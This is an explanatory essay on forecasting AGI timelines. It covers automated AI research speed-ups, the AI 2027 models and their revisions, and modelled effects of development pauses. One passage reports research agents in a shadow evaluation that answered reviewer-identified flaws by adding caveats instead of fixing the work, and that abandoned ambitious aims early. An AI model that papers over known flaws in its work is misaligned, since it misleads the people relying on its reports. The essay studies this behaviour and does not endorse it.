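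General models now do some of the work that used to need specialised systems. The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve, for example, can do what AlphaTensor did, along with many other tasks, and general models have begun to design proteins. Genewein and colleagues list other recent feats, including moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

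This makes Drexler's claim easier to believe, because one model can supply hundreds of services and switch between them. But most of the examples are checkable tasks. The translated program has to pass its tests, and a security flaw is real if an attack on it works.

Checks also affect whether services can together complete a project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and the service for each step gets it right 95% of the time. If any uncorrected error spoils the project, then without review it succeeds only 36% of the time. A reviewing service that catches and fixes nine errors in ten raises this to 90%, but one that catches and fixes half raises it to only 60%. Software tests can often catch most errors, but a mistake in choosing a research question may not come to light for months.

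Drexler's route to general ability is convincing for work that divides into parts with reliable checks. Other work needs someone's judgement in place of those checks. People can provide it while AI handles the rest, but then the collection of AI systems is not AGI, and the people limit how fast it works.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a new kind of test that they helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call it a shadow evaluation:

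1. The authors of a good unpublished paper write down its main research question.
2. An AI agent tries to answer the question, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.
3. The agent writes its own paper.
4. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, review it.

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approaches after that. Both stopped with more than half of their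 AI model budget unspent.

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of trying something else. This is a problem for Drexler's position, because services for proposing ideas, running experiments and criticising results were available but together did not produce good research.

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that gets half its papers accepted would still have both rejected a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The record of what the agents did is stronger evidence than the two rejections, because reviewer bias can't explain why an agent abandoned a good idea on its first day. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early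 conclusions. If the agents got stuck, better software for managing them might help even without a better model.

A single round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing. Even if it is, open-ended ability may still be improving quickly. If the score on checkable tasks rises from 20 to 90 while the score on open-ended tasks rises from 10 to 40, the gap grows from 10 points to 50, but the open-ended score quadruples. The recent jump in the best score on Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work suggests that AI is improving at less checkable work too.

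Companies could also train models directly on open-ended projects. Suppose each project uses $5,000 of computing and takes an expert ten hours to grade. Ten thousand projects would need $50 million of computing, which a leading company could afford, and 100,000 hours of grading, or about 50 experts working for a year. AI graders would be much cheaper, but they may reward papers that merely look good. The cost of reliable grading may therefore limit this training more than the cost of computing.

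Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They treat delays such as slow clinical trials as problems to work on, asking how testing could become faster and what prevents computer simulations from replacing part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the background to this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

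Slow institutions don't necessarily delay AGI. If AGI means a system that *can* do nearly all intellectual work, it arrives once such a system exists, even if hospitals and courts take another 20 years to use it. Slow institutions would delay AGI if AI has to learn from real use before it can become general.

### Wide deployment and data from real work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will take over a large share of those jobs before it can fully take over research, because research requires much more than abstract reasoning.

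In one analysis, only six of the 14 tasks that a standard American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists were judged doable by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. If the time each task takes is proportional to its importance in the survey, those six tasks take up 40% of the job, and doing them instantly would make a medical scientist only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the job requires things like handling tissue samples, planning long studies and using laboratory equipment.

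Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. Long-term planning and coordination do matter in AI research, and agents were weak at long-term planning in the shadow evaluations. But AI can design a better training method without first learning physical skills such as handling toxic chemicals.

Erdil and Barnett also calculate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. This is a reason to expect AI to earn most of its money outside research and development, but it doesn't imply that automated research can't bring AGI sooner. An AI company could earn nearly all its revenue from customer service and still get its best new algorithms from automated research.

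Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will transform the rest of the economy before it fully automates research. Recent events count against that order. AI has solved famous mathematical problems and now writes most of Anthropic's code, while most ordinary office jobs still need people. This doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns the *full* automation of research, but it does show that AI can contribute a great deal to research before it has transformed the rest of the economy.

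Erdil and Barnett's argument about data is stronger. They doubt that clever AI researchers can make up for a lack of experimental results. If ideas and experiments are about as hard to substitute for each other as workers and machines in American factories, software alone would improve less than tenfold before progress stalled. The comparison with factories is only a guess, because they acknowledge that no good estimate exists for AI research.

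AI may need records of what works in real jobs to become general. Agents produce such records when they handle insurance claims, negotiate with suppliers or run projects, but mathematics problems do not contain this information. If AI does need these records, slow adoption by companies would delay AGI, and the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise would affect when it arrives.

AI may be able to supply some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments, and that AI could help design them. A simulated company with difficult customers and changing plans might teach a model much of what it would learn in a real one. But the simulation would have to be realistic, and only experience with real companies can show whether it is.

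### Signs that transfer is succeeding or failing

The most direct test is to give each new generation of models the same two sets of unpublished tasks, one checkable and one open-ended, and have experts grade the open-ended work without knowing which model produced it. If one generation gains ten points on the checkable tasks and six on the open-ended ones, and the next generation does the same, progress is carrying over at a steady rate. If the next generation instead gains ten and three, that rate has halved, and a forecaster who follows only mathematics and coding scores will expect AGI too soon.

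Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations with newer models. If several papers out of 20 were accepted, that would be good evidence of transfer, especially if the agents had no special training for such projects. Two or three more generations of models that set records in mathematics but still abandon their best research ideas on the first day would suggest the opposite. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes tests of more ordinary work, such as developing a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store, which takes many steps besides writing code.

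A good test of Drexler's claim would be to record how many examples and hours of expert help a company's models need to reach a professional standard in each new job that has no automatic score. If the tenth such job takes a tenth as much effort as the first, the services are adding up to something general. If the effort doesn't fall, the company is developing each ability separately, and the number of jobs left to cover matters more than the speed of algorithmic research.

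A model that learns on the job would be the clearest sign of progress toward general ability. To test for this, an employer could compare an agent that has worked in an office for a month with a fresh copy that has access to the same documents. If the experienced agent does much better on new assignments, and keeps improving in the second and third months, AI will have gained an ability that helps with almost any kind of work.

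## How to turn a research speed-up into an earlier date for AGI

To turn a speed-up into a date, a forecaster estimates how many years of progress remain at the old pace and works out how soon a faster pace will cover them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix a test for AGI, and keep to it.
2. Estimate the remaining distance *D*, which is how many years AGI would take if capabilities kept improving at the pace they had before AI contributed much.
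3. Choose a path *s*(*t*) for the speed-up factor of AI capabilities from now on.
4. Add up the progress along that path. AGI arrives at the time *T* when the total reaches *D*:

∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt = D

A year of research at twice the old pace achieves what would otherwise take two years. If AGI would take *D* years at the old pace but takes *T* years with the speed-up, it arrives *D* − *T* years sooner.

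Suppose that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's best models. If effective compute grew tenfold a year at the old pace, as in the earlier example, *D* is six years. The date then depends on what happens to the speed-up:

| Path of the speed-up in capabilities | Years until AGI | Years saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Twofold for one year, then back to the old pace | 5 | 1 |
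| Twofold at first, with the extra pace halving every year | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Twofold, but starting only in two years | 4 | 2 |
| Twofold throughout | 3 | 3 |
| Twofold at first, and doubling every year | 1.6 | 4.4 |

In the last row, *s*(*t*) is 2 × 2^t, and the total reaches six when 2^T is 1 + 3 ln 2, or about 3.08.

Four of these paths start from the same doubling of research speed today, but their dates for AGI range from 1.6 to 5 years away. How the speed-up changes after today therefore affects the date more than its current size does. Across METR's range for Anthropic, a constant speed-up of 1.3 times puts AGI 4.6 years away, and a constant speed-up of 3 times puts it 2 years away.

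The table also assumes that all the remaining work goes faster. Suppose AI speeds up only half of it, such as the search for better algorithms, while the other half, such as learning from long projects in real companies, takes as long as before. If the second half can start only when the first is done, a constant doubling of the first half's speed gives 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 years. If the two run side by side and each would take the full six years without AI's help, AGI is still six years away because the second half is no faster.

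This assumption matters most, because it sets a minimum time that no speed-up can shorten. Even the steepest path in the table takes four years instead of 1.6 if half the work has to follow at the old pace. The second most important assumption is how long the speed-up lasts.

How much *D* matters depends on how the speed-up changes over time. If AGI is 12 years away at the old pace instead of six, it arrives only nine months later if the speed-up doubles every year, but six years later if research runs at double speed for one year and then returns to the old pace.

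A forecaster who can't choose between paths can give each a probability. With *D* at six years, the forecaster might assign 20% to the yearly doubling, 30% to the constant doubling, 30% to the one-year doubling, and 20% to the case in which half the work runs alongside at the old pace. The chance of AGI is then 20% within 1.6 years, 50% within three, and 80% within five. Published models use the same method with thousands of simulated futures.

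### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures the remaining distance to AGI in effective compute. It extends Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Davidson added the feedback that occurs when AI starts to help with AI research, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains.

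AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) splits software and hardware research into many tasks. It calculates total research effort from the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for running AI and the compute for experiments. That effort raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute and lets AI do more of the tasks. The model therefore generates *s*(*t*) instead of taking it as an input from the forecaster.

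The time to AGI depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do them all. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100%, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. A 10,000-fold gap would take four years to close if effective compute grew tenfold a year, so closing it in three would require an average speed-up of only 1.33 times.

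With its original settings, Davidson's model gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with the newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date moved about a decade earlier because ordinary progress was faster than expected, and the way the model treats AI's help with research did not change. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

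### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff. In it, a "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines the superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The forecasters estimated when it would arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons.

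The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI. Readers often mistake it for their median, the date by which they thought superhuman AI more likely than not, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

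Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a version of the calculation above for the period after the superhuman coder. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next (*D*) and how much AI would speed up the research at each milestone (*s*). In an invented example, people alone would need six years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes progress five times as fast at the first milestone and 25 times as fast at the second. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each unit of progress in between, getting from the first to the second takes about seven months.

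The model had serious faults. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* attacked it in detail, and one of the forecasters accepted some of the criticisms. The project published a new model in December 2025. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for four reasons:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| New settings, mostly for how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
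| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiment compute included as an input | About 1 year later |

Part of the second change corrected a conceptual mistake. The old model didn't properly allow for diminishing returns. It implicitly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The rest of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, and about half of that difference was due to a bug.

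The new model represents research automation as two skills. Coding ability lets a company carry out experiments faster, but improving it helps less and less as experiment compute runs short. "Research taste" is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and it gets more value out of each experiment. The forecast passes through a series of milestones:

- An automated coder can replace all of a company's programmers.
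- A superhuman AI researcher also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people for AI research.
- A "top-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. This is somewhat stricter than AGI as most forecasters define it.
- Superintelligence is far better than the best people.

The model is weakest at the third milestone, which depends on a conversion from research ability to general ability that AI Futures Project calls "very rough". If checkable work improves much faster than open-ended work, the model will predict AGI too early even if its forecast for AI research is right.

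The date also depends heavily on settings for which there is little data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight settings instead of 33, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

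### How the project's dates have moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2024 have moved in both directions, and they concern three different milestones:

| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
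| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also shortened the tasks that an automated coder would need to complete with 80% success, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

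A simplified calculation shows how much such choices matter. Suppose that today's agents succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. Reaching tasks that take three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would require 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time. Reaching tasks that take one working year would require 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new doubling time. Together, the two revisions bring the date forward by about two years, and the change from three working years to one is a judgement about what the milestone requires.

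By August the forecasters had two alternatives to time horizons, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is company revenue. The other, which they prefer, is how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the coding speed-up factor and extrapolate the result until it is large enough for an automated coder. For example, if AI made programmers twice as fast and this excess doubled every six months, after 19 months they would be ten times as fast as without AI. The speed-up measures AI's usefulness more directly than a benchmark does, but the method depends on programmers judging their own speed correctly.

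The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up capabilities progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

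Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the main model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

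Nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method also relies heavily on one uncertain number, METR's estimate of how much AI is helping. It discards every simulated future in which AI is helping less than that, and in most of the few that remain, AI goes on to help a great deal. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

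The first method shows that the forecasters disagree with others about how far away the superhuman researcher was at the old pace of research. It assumes no further acceleration, so reaching that milestone between July and September 2027 means eight to ten months of research at about twice the old pace, or about a year and a half at the old pace. Someone who thinks the milestone was six years away at the old pace would apply the same doubling and predict late 2029. One reason to think it was more than a year and a half away is that the agents abandoned their best ideas on the first day of an open-ended project.

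The project's comparisons of real progress with *AI 2027* have changed just as much. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and put the takeoff 21 to 32 months later. Dividing those months by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, the pace was nearer 75%, which gives August 2027 to November 2028.

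The speed-up from AI had lagged much further behind. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the project's own grading, the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. If METR is right, it was five months ahead of the scenario by November. AI's help may have grown very quickly in between, or at least one of the two measurements may be well off.

### What other forecasters have said

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, sees "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 in *Import AI 455*. Clark means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He puts the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The forecast is about AI research, so a system could meet it while being much worse than people at other work. The word "plausibly" makes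 it hard to judge whether the forecast has come true.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has no probability attached, so it can't be averaged with Clark's 60%. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% and others don't. Redwood Research expected events to clearly disprove the prediction by mid-2027.

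METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. The survey asked how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how that would affect society. The answers concern *s*(*t*) and its consequences, so turning them into a date for AGI requires a separate estimate of *D*. With only 18 participants, the pilot was better suited to finding where forecasters disagree than to establishing a consensus.

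Forethought states its forecast in the same unit as *D*. It estimates that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. If AGI is still six years away at the old pace when such an explosion begins, the chance that AGI arrives within a year should be between 20% and 60%.

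Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

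This record is a good reason to distrust long forecasts that rest only on expert opinion. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the forecasts we can already score are mostly about benchmarks and other easily measured things.

### Errors that change the date

Forecasters can easily count the same speed-up twice. If *D* is six years at the old pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AGI is about 90 points away. At a recent pace of 29 points a year, it is 3.1 years away. Dividing that by 1.9 to account for AI speeding up research gives 1.6 years, but the recent pace already includes that help. A forecaster who starts from the recent trend should add only further acceleration.

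Another common mistake is to use the speed-up of a task or a researcher as if it applied to capabilities. With the factors calculated earlier for Anthropic, dividing six years by the factor for capabilities (1.5) gives an estimate of four years until AGI. Dividing by the factor for merged code (8) would wrongly give nine months, and dividing by the factor for a researcher's output (2.8) would wrongly give 2.1 years.

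Changing what counts as AGI can shift a forecast more than new evidence about AI does. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 when asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 when asked when every occupation would be automated. A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2030, then a year later predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2028, may not have changed their mind.

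Many forecasts also assume compute will keep growing as it has. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could prevent this. In the earlier example of doubled algorithmic research, capabilities improve 1.48 times as fast as before, so AGI arrives in 4.1 years instead of six. If training compute also grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year instead of 3.3, capabilities improve just 1.14 times as fast as before, and AGI takes 5.3 years, so nearly two thirds of the time saved is lost.

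Companies and governments may also slow progress on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI Futures Project wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same group's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody slows down, so it is compatible with this proposal. A forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much time it would add.

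### What a six-week delay does

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) ran the project's forecasting model with and without the delay. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

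The result is so small because research continues during the delay, using the models the company already has. Suppose that capabilities are improving at twice the old pace and that the new model would raise this to 2.1 times. Over 42 days without the new model, the company loses 42 × 0.1 = 4.2 days of progress at the old pace, which it makes up in two days once it has the model. If it had stopped all work on capabilities instead, progress would have been delayed by the full 42 days.

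A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the same model, using superintelligence as the endpoint:

| Measure | Source | Modelled delay |
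| --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to a top-expert-dominating AI |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
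| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months to a top-expert-dominating AI |

The delay to superintelligence is more than twice as long as the wait, because each late start also delays the next model. It is still much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped slower progress might provide, because researchers can keep using a model that is only slightly worse.

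These calculations are more reliable for comparing measures than for giving dates, because an error in *D* affects the runs with and without the delay similarly. They also don't directly show how much the date of AGI would change for the world. If a rival is one month behind Anthropic and keeps working, Anthropic alone can't postpone AGI by much more than a month.
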